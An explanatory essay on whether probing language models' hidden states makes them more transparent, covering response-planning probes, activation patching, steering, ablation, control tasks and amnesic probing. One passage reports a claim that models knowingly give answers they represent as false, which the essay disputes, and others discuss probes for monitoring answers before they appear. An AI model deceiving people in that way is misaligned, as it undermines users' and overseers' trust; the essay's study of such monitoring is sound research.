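# Explaining language model outputs through hidden representations: what it adds to transparency and where it stops

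## Hidden states, probes and what counts as an explanation

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Before producing the first token of an answer, the model converts the whole prompt into a large collection of numbers, some of which carry information about much later parts of the answer. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, used such numbers to predict how long a response would be and which option a multiple-choice answer would end on. This kind of research belongs to interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Researchers disagree about whether such research makes language models more transparent, partly because they weigh the experiments differently and partly because they want different things from transparency.

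### From the prompt to the first token

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet and had them write the second. One of their prompts has the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break, and a suitable continuation is "and hoped that dawn would end the night". Models first split the prompt into tokens. Google's Gemma-3 models use separate tokens for the comma and the line break, while Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama-3 use one token for both. Either way, the last token of the prompt is punctuation and has no rhyme of its own.

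The model then gives each token a list of numbers, 5,376 of them in Gemma-3-27B (the version with 27 billion parameters), and passes the lists through a stack of layers, 62 in that model. Every layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each token's list separately. Both steps add their output to the list that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the result as a sum, which looks like this if one leaves out a rescaling step:

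H(after layer 10) = H(after layer 9) + attention output of layer 10 + MLP output of layer 10

This running total is the token's residual stream. Its value at one layer is a hidden state, which papers also call an activation or a hidden representation. In Gemma-3-27B, the last token of the prompt has 62 hidden states, one per layer, which together contain about 333,000 numbers. Since that token started out as punctuation, any information about "fright" in its hidden states must have come through attention.

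The model turns the last of these 62 states into a score for every token in its vocabulary, roughly 262,000 of them. Greedy decoding, the simplest way to generate text, picks the token with the highest score, here "and", as the first token of the answer. The model appends this token to the text, computes hidden states for the token, picks the next one, and so on.

"Night" comes seven words after "and", but the hidden state at the line break may already favour it, in which case the model chooses the words in between to lead up to it. That state may instead hold only the sound, so that "light" or "sight" would still do. Or perhaps nothing at the line break matters, and the model picks up the rhyme from "fright" only when it reaches the end of the line. All three would produce the same couplet, so we can't tell from the text alone which one is right.

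### How a probe works

A probe is a small predictor that someone trains to read one property from the hidden states of a model whose own parameters stay fixed. Dong and colleagues built theirs to read response attributes, meaning properties of the whole answer, and they required that the first token of the answer should not give the attribute away. Suppose the attribute is length. The researchers run many prompts through the model and store the hidden states at the end of each prompt. They let the model answer every prompt by greedy decoding, and label each answer with the number of tokens in it. They then train the probe on 60% of the resulting pairs, use 20% to choose among versions of the probe, and test on the remaining 20%, which the probe has never seen. In symbols:

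h(H) → g(y)

H is the stored hidden state, y is the answer the model later writes, g is the rule that turns the answer into a label (here, by counting tokens), and h is the probe, which takes only H as input. If h(H) is close to g(y) on the test prompts, H contained information about the label before the model had written anything.

How much a good score means depends on what type of predictor h is. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds the products, so it can only detect a property that corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. Dong and colleagues instead used small neural networks with one layer of between 1 and 1,024 units between input and output. Such a network can also detect combinations of features, such as an attribute that holds when exactly one of two features is present. No linear probe can detect that attribute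 from those two features.

That extra power is also a problem, because a flexible probe may compute the attribute from other things in the hidden state or memorise its training examples. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is encoded in a hidden state from one that is merely computable from it. One check is to retrain the probe on random labels. If it reaches 85% accuracy on the real labels and 80% on the random ones, the 85% is very weak evidence about the model. So a property counts as decodable only relative to a stated baseline, and much of the later argument is about which baseline is fair.

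The scores that researchers report answer different questions:

- F1 is for attributes that come in categories, and combines how often the probe's alarms are right with how many of the real cases it catches. If a probe flags ten answers as wrong, eight of them really are wrong, and there were sixteen wrong answers in total, the two rates are 0.8 and 0.5 and the F1 score is about 0.62. One has to compare this with chance, which is about 0.5 for a balanced yes-or-no attribute and about 0.25 for a choice among four equally common animals.
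- Rank correlation (Spearman's or Kendall's) measures only whether the probe gets the order right. A probe that predicts 100, 200 and 300 tokens for answers of 50, 400 and 900 tokens scores a perfect 1.
- Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss. The same three predictions are off by 50, 200 and 600 tokens, an average of about 283.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two wrong ones 0.6 and 0.2, the correct answer comes out ahead in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5.

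In the length example, the choice of score matters because a probe can rank answers perfectly by length and still be useless for estimating how many tokens to set aside.

### Changing a hidden state instead of reading it

A probe could predict a model's answer from information that has no effect on that answer. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. This seems to happen with rhymes. Ma and Rui found rhyme information at the line break in several models, but only one of those models used it there. To find out whether a model causally uses some piece of information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes accordingly. They have three main ways of doing this.

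Activation patching is the most direct method. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting hidden states in one run of the model with states saved from a run on a different input. Ma and Rui ran their model on the "fright" line and replaced the hidden state at the last word, in an early layer, with the one from a line ending in "fear". The input text still ended in "fright", but in one of the resulting completions the second line became "and hoped that someone would appear". The rhyme matched the replacement state rather than the visible word, which no probe score could have established.

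Researchers can also locate the information by repeating the swap at different tokens and layers. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses a pair of texts in which either a linguist or an actor sees a student, and the model has to complete "the student will be seen by the". The swap works at the word "linguist" or "actor" in early layers and at the final token in late layers, so the information moves along the sentence as the computation proceeds. However, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of replacement input and success measure can change the conclusions drawn from patching, and gave tentative evidence that some replacements cause behaviour unlike anything the model normally does.

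In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model generates. A common recipe is to average the hidden states over many lines that end in one rhyme sound, do the same for a second sound, and subtract:

v = average H (second sound) − average H (first sound)

They then add a multiple of v to the hidden state on a new line with the first sound, and count how often the output rhymes with the second. Success shows that this direction can influence the output, but not that the model ordinarily gets its rhymes that way. Barez and colleagues note that the added vector may affect several features at once or act through a pathway the model does not normally use.

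Ablation goes the other way and removes something. If a linear probe reads a property along a direction w, one can subtract from H whatever part of it lies along w:

H(new) = H − (H·w / ‖w‖²) w

Ablation removes the part of a hidden state that lies along the probe's direction. If the hidden state is H = (3, 4) and the probe uses only the first number, w = (1, 0), ablation leaves (0, 4). If the model then gets worse at the relevant task, that is evidence that it needed the information. If it doesn't get worse, the result is inconclusive, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Ablation tests whether information is necessary, while patching and steering test whether supplying it is enough to shift the output.

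### Three things that "transparency" can mean

People who ask for the couplet model to be more transparent might want different things. Some might want to know in advance that the second line will end in "night". A probe can predict this, and for some purposes prediction is enough. For example, a company that can forecast the length of answers can allocate its computers better, regardless of what information the forecast uses. Others might want to know which hidden state produced "night", which requires interventions. Others might want an explanation they can follow of why the line ended as it did.

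A finding about hidden states can meet one standard for an explanation without meeting the others. A probe may make correct predictions from a state that has no effect on the output. A researcher may show that a particular state controls the rhyme without knowing how that state arose or what else contributes. Barez and colleagues state that an intervention that changes a behaviour supports a much weaker claim than an identified mechanism does. A complete list of the relevant layers and directions might also be accurate but mean nothing to most readers. To test whether an explanation helps people, the survey proposes comparing how well they predict what the model will do with and without it. If they are right 70% of the time with the explanation and 55% without it, the explanation improves their accuracy by 15 percentage points.

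An explanation can help people and still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish how plausible an explanation is to people from how faithful it is, or how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output. They imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words a model relied on, but instead highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions with this system because the sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though every highlight is false as a claim about what the model did.

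In their more worrying example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

The same thing can happen when the explanation comes from a hidden state. A verbaliser is a language model that describes another model's hidden states in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a verbaliser describing a model as deciding to soften bad news. This description reads well but could still be wrong about what the model is doing.

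Judging whether an explanation is faithful is hard because there is no known correct explanation to compare it with. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) makes this point about the explanations that language models give of themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment doesn't help, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers are left with indirect tests, such as scrambling the model's parameters. If a method still produces the same explanation afterward, it cannot have been explaining the model. But such tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with results that can vary between tasks and models.

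Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the model, so some input will always expose a gap between the two. It is more useful to establish how far one can rely on the explanation for a given task or kind of input. For example, "The model settled on the rhyme at the line break" might explain one model's couplets well but not another's.

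Researchers mostly disagree along three lines. Some hold that if a probe can decode attributes of a response from hidden states, the model is planning its answer, and that reading those attributes makes the model more transparent. Critics reply that reading a hidden state does not explain an output, since the model may not use the information the probe reads. Others think prediction is useful even without an explanation. The evidence bears on four questions: whether the probe detects a plan or only the prompt, whether the model uses the decoded information, whether hidden states reveal more than the model's own words, and whether anyone can translate a hidden state into a sentence that readers can trust.

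## The case that encoded plans make language models more transparent

Until a language model has written the telling words of an answer, its users usually don't know what the answer will be. Dong and colleagues describe this as being "blind to the model's output tendency", and they suggest that hidden states could give people earlier notice. The full argument has four premises:

1. Before a model writes the first token of an answer, a probe can decode some attributes of the whole answer from the model's hidden states.
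2. The probe succeeds because the model has already settled those attributes, so what it decodes is the model's plan.
3. People who know the plan can anticipate the answer, check it before it appears, or stop it.
4. A system is more transparent and predictable if people can do these things than if they can only read its answers afterwards.

If all four hold, reading hidden states makes language models more transparent and predictable.

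Premise 1 is about attributes, not exact words. In all three models that Ma and Rui tested, linear probes for the token eight places ahead in ordinary text did no better than guessing from how common each token is. This result is compatible with the argument, because a model might settle its conclusion before its wording, just as someone may know they are going to decline an invitation before they have chosen the words of the reply.

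Premise 2 is harder to establish. Its best support would come from questions where a model must explain its reasoning before naming an option from A to E. The right letter depends on the order in which the options are listed, so it can't be predicted from the topic alone. If a probe can still decode "B" at the end of the prompt, that suggests the model had picked B before it began to explain, which would matter to anyone who assumed that the explanation led to the choice.

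However, "plan" has a weak and a strong sense. Dong and colleagues use the weak one, concluding that the model plans if the probe predicts the attribute non-trivially, so premise 2 follows automatically from premise 1. In the strong, everyday sense, a plan guides what the planner does next, and a good probe score doesn't establish that. The weak sense is enough for anticipating or stopping an answer, but changing the answer by changing the plan requires the strong one.

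A probe can predict the length of a response even if the model hasn't planned it. If a prompt asks for 200 words, for example, the probe could predict the length just by detecting the request. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on getting models to follow length instructions, treats a high correlation between an early probe and the final length as a sign that the model has "implicitly decided on the response length".

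Researchers disagree on four questions that bear on different premises. Two test premise 2: whether the probe detects a plan or only the prompt, and whether the model uses the decoded information. A plan with no effect on the answer is a plan only in the weak sense. Premise 3 depends on whether hidden states reveal more than the model's own words, because it would matter much less if people could learn the same things by asking the model. Premise 4 depends on what "transparent" means. If people only want to predict answers, the premise is close to true by definition. If they want to understand why the model gave an answer, someone has to translate the hidden state into a sentence that readers can trust.

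### Representation engineering, an earlier version of the hope

The idea of reading and steering models from the inside predates the work on response planning. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) presented it as a route to transparency. They contrasted it with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through individual neurons and their connections. That approach takes a lot of manual effort, and they doubted that it could fully explain neural networks even in principle. They proposed instead to study patterns across whole populations of neurons and to look there for things that matter to safety, such as honesty or power-seeking.

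Their basic method finds a direction for a concept. For truthfulness, they showed a model statements that varied in how true they were, each followed by the unfinished sentence "The amount of truthfulness is". They saved the hidden state at the last token, subtracted these states in pairs, and took the direction along which the differences varied most. Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough. They then scored new statements along this direction, as a linear probe would.

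The researchers tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common misconceptions. The standard way to score the multiple-choice version is to check which option the model assigns the highest probability as text. By that measure, three sizes of Meta's Llama-2-Chat averaged 32.3%. Asking the models to rate the truth of each option in words raised the average to 47.2%. Scoring the options along the truthfulness direction raised it to between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on which examples the researchers used to find the direction. The gap was largest for the 70-billion-parameter model, which went from 29.9% to as much as 69.8%. But for the 13-billion version, one of the three directions did slightly worse than asking the model in words (49.6% against 50.3%).

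Zou and colleagues attributed the low standard scores largely to dishonesty, meaning that models knowingly gave answers they represented as false. That conclusion goes well beyond the scores, which show only that a direction in the hidden states separates true options from false ones better than text likelihood does. A model may rate a misconception as likely text because people often write it, which is not dishonest.

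They treat evidence more cautiously. They separate correlation, which is all a reading method establishes by itself, from three kinds of intervention. Two of these, manipulation and termination, correspond to steering and ablation. In the third, recovery, researchers remove the concept completely and then put the direction back to test whether the direction is enough to restore performance.

In *Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency* (2023), Zou et al. warn that a method that reads a concept well may not be able to control it, and that a reading method deserves more trust if it can also control the concept. They raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points over the standard score by altering models' internal states to increase honesty. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, still divides the work into reading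 and control.

Zou and colleagues mostly measured how a model represents text it is reading or writing. Dong and colleagues tried to predict text the model had not yet written, but all of their experiments are correlational.

### Six attributes of an unwritten answer

Dong and colleagues tested premise 1 on six attributes of a response, which they sorted into structure (its shape), content (particular words in it) and behaviour (how it compares with the truth).

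| Group | Attribute | What the model had to do | What the probe had to predict | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Response length | Follow an ordinary instruction | Number of tokens | UltraChat, AlpacaEval |
| Structure | Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | Number of steps | GSM8K, MATH |
| Content | Character choice | Continue a story with a new animal character | Which of four common animals appears | TinyStories, ROCStories |
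| Content | Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose | Option A to E | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA |
| Behaviour | Answer correctness | Analyse a hard question, then choose | Right or wrong | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge |
| Behaviour | Factual consistency | Discuss a statement, then support it or express doubt | Whether the stance fits the truth | CREAK, FEVER |

One story prompt opens with a big car named Dependable, and a model continued the story by having the car meet a chatty parrot. In one of the factual prompts, a model was asked to discuss the false claim that Warner Bros. made *The Wizard of Oz*. It replied that it was unsure because the statement appeared to be incorrect, which counts as a stance that fits the truth. Dong and colleagues call the correctness task "answer confidence", but its label only records whether the model chose the right option, and a model can be confident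 in a wrong answer.

Dong and colleagues tried to keep the first token from giving the attribute away. In their example, a model has to answer yes or no in the language of the question, and a probe could tell "oui" from "yes" by detecting French, even if the model hadn't planned anything. They therefore had models write an analysis before the answer, and threw out stories that mention the animal in the first two words.

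The main experiments used base and tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, eight models in all. A base model has only learned to continue text, while a tuned one has been further trained to follow instructions. The base models needed a few worked examples in the prompt to do the tasks at all, so differences between the two versions may partly come from the prompts.

For each model and task, the researchers trained their one-hidden-layer probes in eleven sizes on every layer of the model, using the 60:20:20 split, which makes 352 combinations of size and layer for a 32-layer model. They reported the test score of the best combination, averaged over three random seeds. Before training, they dropped answers of more than 1,000 tokens and solutions of more than eight steps, and they balanced the categories so that always guessing the most common one would give no advantage.

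The reported scores may overstate how well the probes work "before the first token". To get more examples, Dong and colleagues also cut answers off some tokens before the revealing word, or before the end in the length task, and saved the hidden state at the cut, when the model had already written part of its answer. They put each cut answer in the same split as its original, so the test data seem to include these mid-answer states as well as states from the end of the prompt.

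### How well the probes did

Dong and colleagues report rank correlations for every model on the two numerical attributes. The arrows mark probes that they trained on one dataset and tested on another.

| Model | Length, UltraChat | Length, UltraChat → AlpacaEval | Steps, GSM8K | Steps, GSM8K → MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (tuned) | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (tuned) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
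| Mistral-7B-Instruct (tuned) | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct (tuned) | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B (base) | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-7B (base) | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

These are Spearman correlations. Kendall correlations are lower but easier to interpret, because they depend directly on how many pairs of answers the probe orders correctly. For length in the tuned Qwen2 model, the Kendall correlation is 0.66, which means (ignoring ties) that the probe picks the longer of two answers about 83% of the time. On the unfamiliar dataset it drops to 0.46, or 73% of pairs. For the base version of Llama-2 on the unfamiliar dataset, it is 0.15, or about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

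Dong and colleagues infer from these results that models learn to plan content and behaviour in their initial training, but need tuning to reinforce how they plan structure. The length results fit this, since every tuned model does much better than its base version. The results for reasoning steps don't fit, because the base version of Qwen2 does slightly better than the tuned one within GSM8K, and all four base models match or beat their tuned versions when the probes move from GSM8K to MATH.

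The difference is larger when measured by Pearson correlation, which shows how closely the predictions follow a straight line. For Llama-2 on MATH, the correlation is 0.56 in the base model and 0.12 in the tuned one. So tuning seems to help with length in particular, not with structure in general.

The other four attributes are categories, so the researchers scored the probes' predictions by F1. Dong and colleagues report that the probes beat chance on all four, both within and across datasets. They take the transfer across datasets as evidence that the probes detect patterns in the task rather than quirks of one set of prompts. That seems right, but harder maths problems need more steps in both GSM8K and MATH, so a probe that only detected problem difficulty would also transfer.

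### Where the information sits and when it appears

Dong and colleagues found that larger probes soon stopped helping, which eases the concern that a flexible probe may work out most of the answer itself rather than read it from the model's hidden representations. Performance levelled off at around 8 units for behaviour attributes, 16 for structure and 32 for content, and always before 128. Beyond that, extra units sometimes made the probe worse. They conclude that the patterns are salient, and that behaviour is the easiest to read and content the hardest.

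This is decent evidence that the probe doesn't compute everything itself. Under greedy decoding the prompt fully determines the answer, so a powerful enough predictor could in principle work out any attribute of the answer by imitating the whole model, but eight units can't do that. Even a probe with eight units has about 33,000 weights to fit, though, because each hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers. *How Much is Left?* (2026), a later study of how many tokens remain in an answer, uses a single linear layer, which makes it clearer that the information was there in a simple form.

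The groups also differ in which layers hold the information:

- Structure attributes are hard to decode in early layers, easiest in the middle, and somewhat harder again at the end.
- Content attributes peak in later layers. In some models they appear suddenly and in others they build up gradually.
- Behaviour attributes are about equally decodable everywhere except in the first few layers.

Dong and colleagues argue that this build-up points to learned computation and not "simple statistical correlations", since the information is missing from the first layers. But the last token is often the same for every prompt, so the first layers would also lack the question's topic and difficulty, which have to arrive through attention. The build-up therefore shows that the probe isn't relying on the last token alone, but it could still be relying on a summary of the question.

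To study the effect of size, Dong and colleagues compared ten tuned models on response length and character choice. The models had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families. The probes did better on larger models within each family, but size predicted their performance poorly across families, which the researchers attribute to other differences such as architecture. They interpret the trend within families as a sign that larger models plan better. That may be right, but larger models also tend to have longer hidden states, which give the probe more numbers to work with.

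They left the behaviour attributes out of this comparison because large models answered too many questions correctly to give a balanced set of right and wrong answers. This is a pity, because predicting wrong answers is probably the most valuable thing a probe could do, and we can't tell from the size comparison whether that gets easier or harder as models improve.

In the last of these experiments, Dong and colleagues tracked the attributes while the model was writing. They applied the probes they had already trained for character choice and answer correctness at evenly spaced points in the answer. For stories, they stopped just before the animal appeared. Probe accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as the model first outlining its answer, then concentrating on the next few words, and finally converging on the outcome as the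 text makes it more obvious.

The final rise is unsurprising, since much of the story or analysis has been written by then. The dip has at least two possible explanations. The model's hidden states may contain less information about the outcome in the middle of an answer. Or the information may still be there in a different form, which the probes fail to detect because they were trained mostly on other points in the text. Training a separate probe at each point would help distinguish between these explanations.

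### What the authors would use it for

Dong and colleagues propose three main uses. An operator could allocate computing power based on how long and complex an answer will be. A system could look up relevant documents when it detects early signs of low confidence, before an error reaches the text, or check an upcoming answer against safety rules. An interface could show a realistic progress bar or suggest splitting up a problem that will take many steps.

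*Do Stop Me Now* (2025), a paper on detecting boilerplate responses early, is already an example of the first of these uses. It cites response planning as a foundation for predicting what kind of answer is coming without generating it in full. None of these uses requires the model to follow a plan in the strong sense.

Steering depends on whether the decoded information influences what the model writes. Dong and colleagues mention the possibility of adjusting an answer in real time based on its predicted attributes, and of training models so that their early plans match their final outputs. But they say their results don't settle whether the information has this influence, and they call for intervention experiments to find out. Patching the hidden states in the animal-story task, for example, would be a direct test.

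The first of Dong and colleagues' two further reservations is that all their labels come from greedy decoding. Many systems sample instead, picking each token at random with likelier tokens favoured, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Suppose a model would introduce a parrot in 40% of its stories, an owl in 35% and something else in the rest. Greedy decoding might produce the parrot every time, and a probe that predicts "parrot" would then score perfectly in the experiment but be wrong for most of the sampled stories. Dong and colleagues suggest averaging the label over, say, ten samples, or training the probe to predict the whole distribution, but they leave both to future work.

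The other reservation is about privacy. If probes expose parts of a model's decision process, they may also expose information when the model is handling sensitive data, and Dong and colleagues ask developers to weigh this before building monitoring systems on probes. This complicates the transparency argument, because the access that lets operators check an answer also lets them see things the answer would have left out.

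### The baselines

How much this evidence supports premise 2 depends on what the probes are compared with. Dong and colleagues compare them with random guessing for the four categorical attributes. For length and reasoning steps, they report correlations, where zero means no relationship, and plot the predictions against a line of perfect accuracy.

The researchers don't report a text-only baseline, which would predict the same attributes from the words of the prompt without access to hidden states. They also don't retrain the probes on random labels. Their precautions against shortcuts cover attributes that show in the first token of the answer, but not those that can be guessed from the question. For example, their prompt about why oceans are important to the global ecosystem clearly calls for a longer answer than a request for a capital city. Similarly, the number of quantities in a maths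 problem hints at the number of steps in the answer, and an obscure medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer.

*How Much is Left?* reports two simple baselines for predicting length, one that always guesses the median and one that counts down. Without them, an average error in tokens might reflect only how long answers in the dataset usually are. Dong and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using correlations, since a constant guess can't rank answers by length. The countdown baseline still matters because their data include answers cut off partway. A predictor based only on whether an answer had just begun or was nearly over could rank some of the remaining lengths correctly.

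The missing text-only baseline is the more serious gap. If a predictor that saw only the prompt reached 0.80 for length, the tuned Qwen2 model's score of 0.85 would mean that the hidden state adds little to what a reader could guess from the prompt. The hidden state would add much more if that predictor reached only 0.40.

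## The case that reading a hidden state does not explain an output

The main criticisms of response-planning research were made before that research began. In the late 2010s, many researchers trained probes to find out what earlier language models had learned about grammar. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the criticisms of this method. Critics argued that a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents, that a model may carry information without using it, and that a probe tests only for the label its researcher chose. These criticisms bear on premise 2, the step from "a probe can decode this attribute" to "the model has settled it".

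### A probe can learn the task by itself

Suppose a probe reads the hidden state for each word in a sentence and labels the word as a noun, a verb and so on. The probe can usually identify the word easily from its hidden state, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech. It could therefore memorise each word's usual part of speech and score well even if the model had learned nothing about grammar.

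To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech. "Cat" might become a preposition, for example, and would then count as one in every sentence. Nobody had trained the model on these labels, so a probe could only get them right by memorising which word had which label. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as:

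selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three are about equally good at the real task. But the network with 1,000 units learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% on the real task. On a harder task, finding which other word each word depends on grammatically, a network of the same size did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

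The larger network also often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the linear probe rarely did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and combined them itself.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that the probe can more easily identify the word from the first layer and look up its label. Dong and colleagues compared layers by score alone, so the patterns they found across layers could partly have a similar cause.

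The natural reply is to use simple probes. Dong and colleagues' probes stopped improving somewhere between 8 and 32 units, close to the size that worked well for ELMo, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of their results. Still, even the linear probe got 71% of the random labels right. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a probe by how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that needs to be complex to predict the labels then scores worse than a simple one with the same accuracy.

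Random labels are not a perfect test of the probe either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a method of probing a model through prompts, which reached 74.5% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe compared, although the method had looked like the best on the paper's other tests. The paper attributes the result to the mistaken assumption that hidden states contain nothing that helps with random labels. They contain the identity of the word, which a probe can use to look up its label.

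It is also unclear how to apply control tasks to whole answers. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words, because words recur. Most prompts don't recur, so a probe that memorises random labels for its training prompts gains nothing on new ones, and its test score will stay near chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports this pattern for small models that track whether a count is odd or even. With labels shuffled across sequences, the control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real probes were almost perfect. This rules out memorisation, but shuffling also breaks the link between a question and its label, so the control can't detect a probe that guesses the length of an answer from the type of question.

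A more useful control shuffles the labels but leaves one suspected shortcut intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer) would lead to success when patched into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of their main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for response length could shuffle labels only among prompts that ask for the same kind of answer. To beat it, a probe would have to detect something beyond the kind of request.

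### Information that a model carries but does not use

Even if a probe learned nothing by itself, it would show only that the information is in the hidden state. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode information that doesn't help with their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From about 393,000 training pairs, they kept the roughly 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied in this set, it couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained other networks on a random sample of the same size, in which tense varied.

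Tense was not much harder for probes to decode from the networks that saw only the past tense, although it should have been if networks encoded only what they needed. For one type of network, the probe identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training (guessing would give 50%). The results for whether the subject was singular or plural were similarly close (78.8% and 79.5%).

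Part of the explanation is that the networks started with a ready-made list of numbers for each word, which already carried information about tense. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random numbers instead, accuracy on tense fell to 61–64% but was still about the same for both kinds of training.

They then built an artificial task without tense or the other complications of real language. A network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about it, which suggests that networks encode irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

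It is hard to say how far these results apply to today's language models. None of the networks tested was a transformer, the design those models use. Today's models have much more room for information they don't use, but they also learn to predict all kinds of text, and almost any property of a text helps to predict some word somewhere. So the experiments show that a probe can score high on a property the network doesn't use at all, but not how often this happens in a model like Qwen2.

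### Removing the information to see what changes

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed to test use directly. They studied BERT, an earlier language model from Google that fills in words in a sentence. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states.
2. Remove the directions the probe uses, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
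3. Measure how much worse the model gets at predicting words, and compare this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.
4. Give the model the correct labels back, retrain its final step, and check whether its performance recovers.

In their first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and got about 94% of words right before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Words right after removing the property | Words right after removing random directions |
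|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start and end of phrases quite well, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing the broad part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a probe did and how much accuracy fell when the information was removed. Six properties are too few to rule out a general relationship, but the phrase results show that a good probe score doesn't guarantee that the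 model uses the information.

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than it looks. The procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random hurt performance almost as much. When the researchers restored the correct labels, performance recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had evidently removed other information too. For broad parts of speech, performance recovered fully.

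The phrase results also depend on the task. When the researchers hid the word so that BERT had to guess it from the context, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Removing random directions instead lowered it to 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess.

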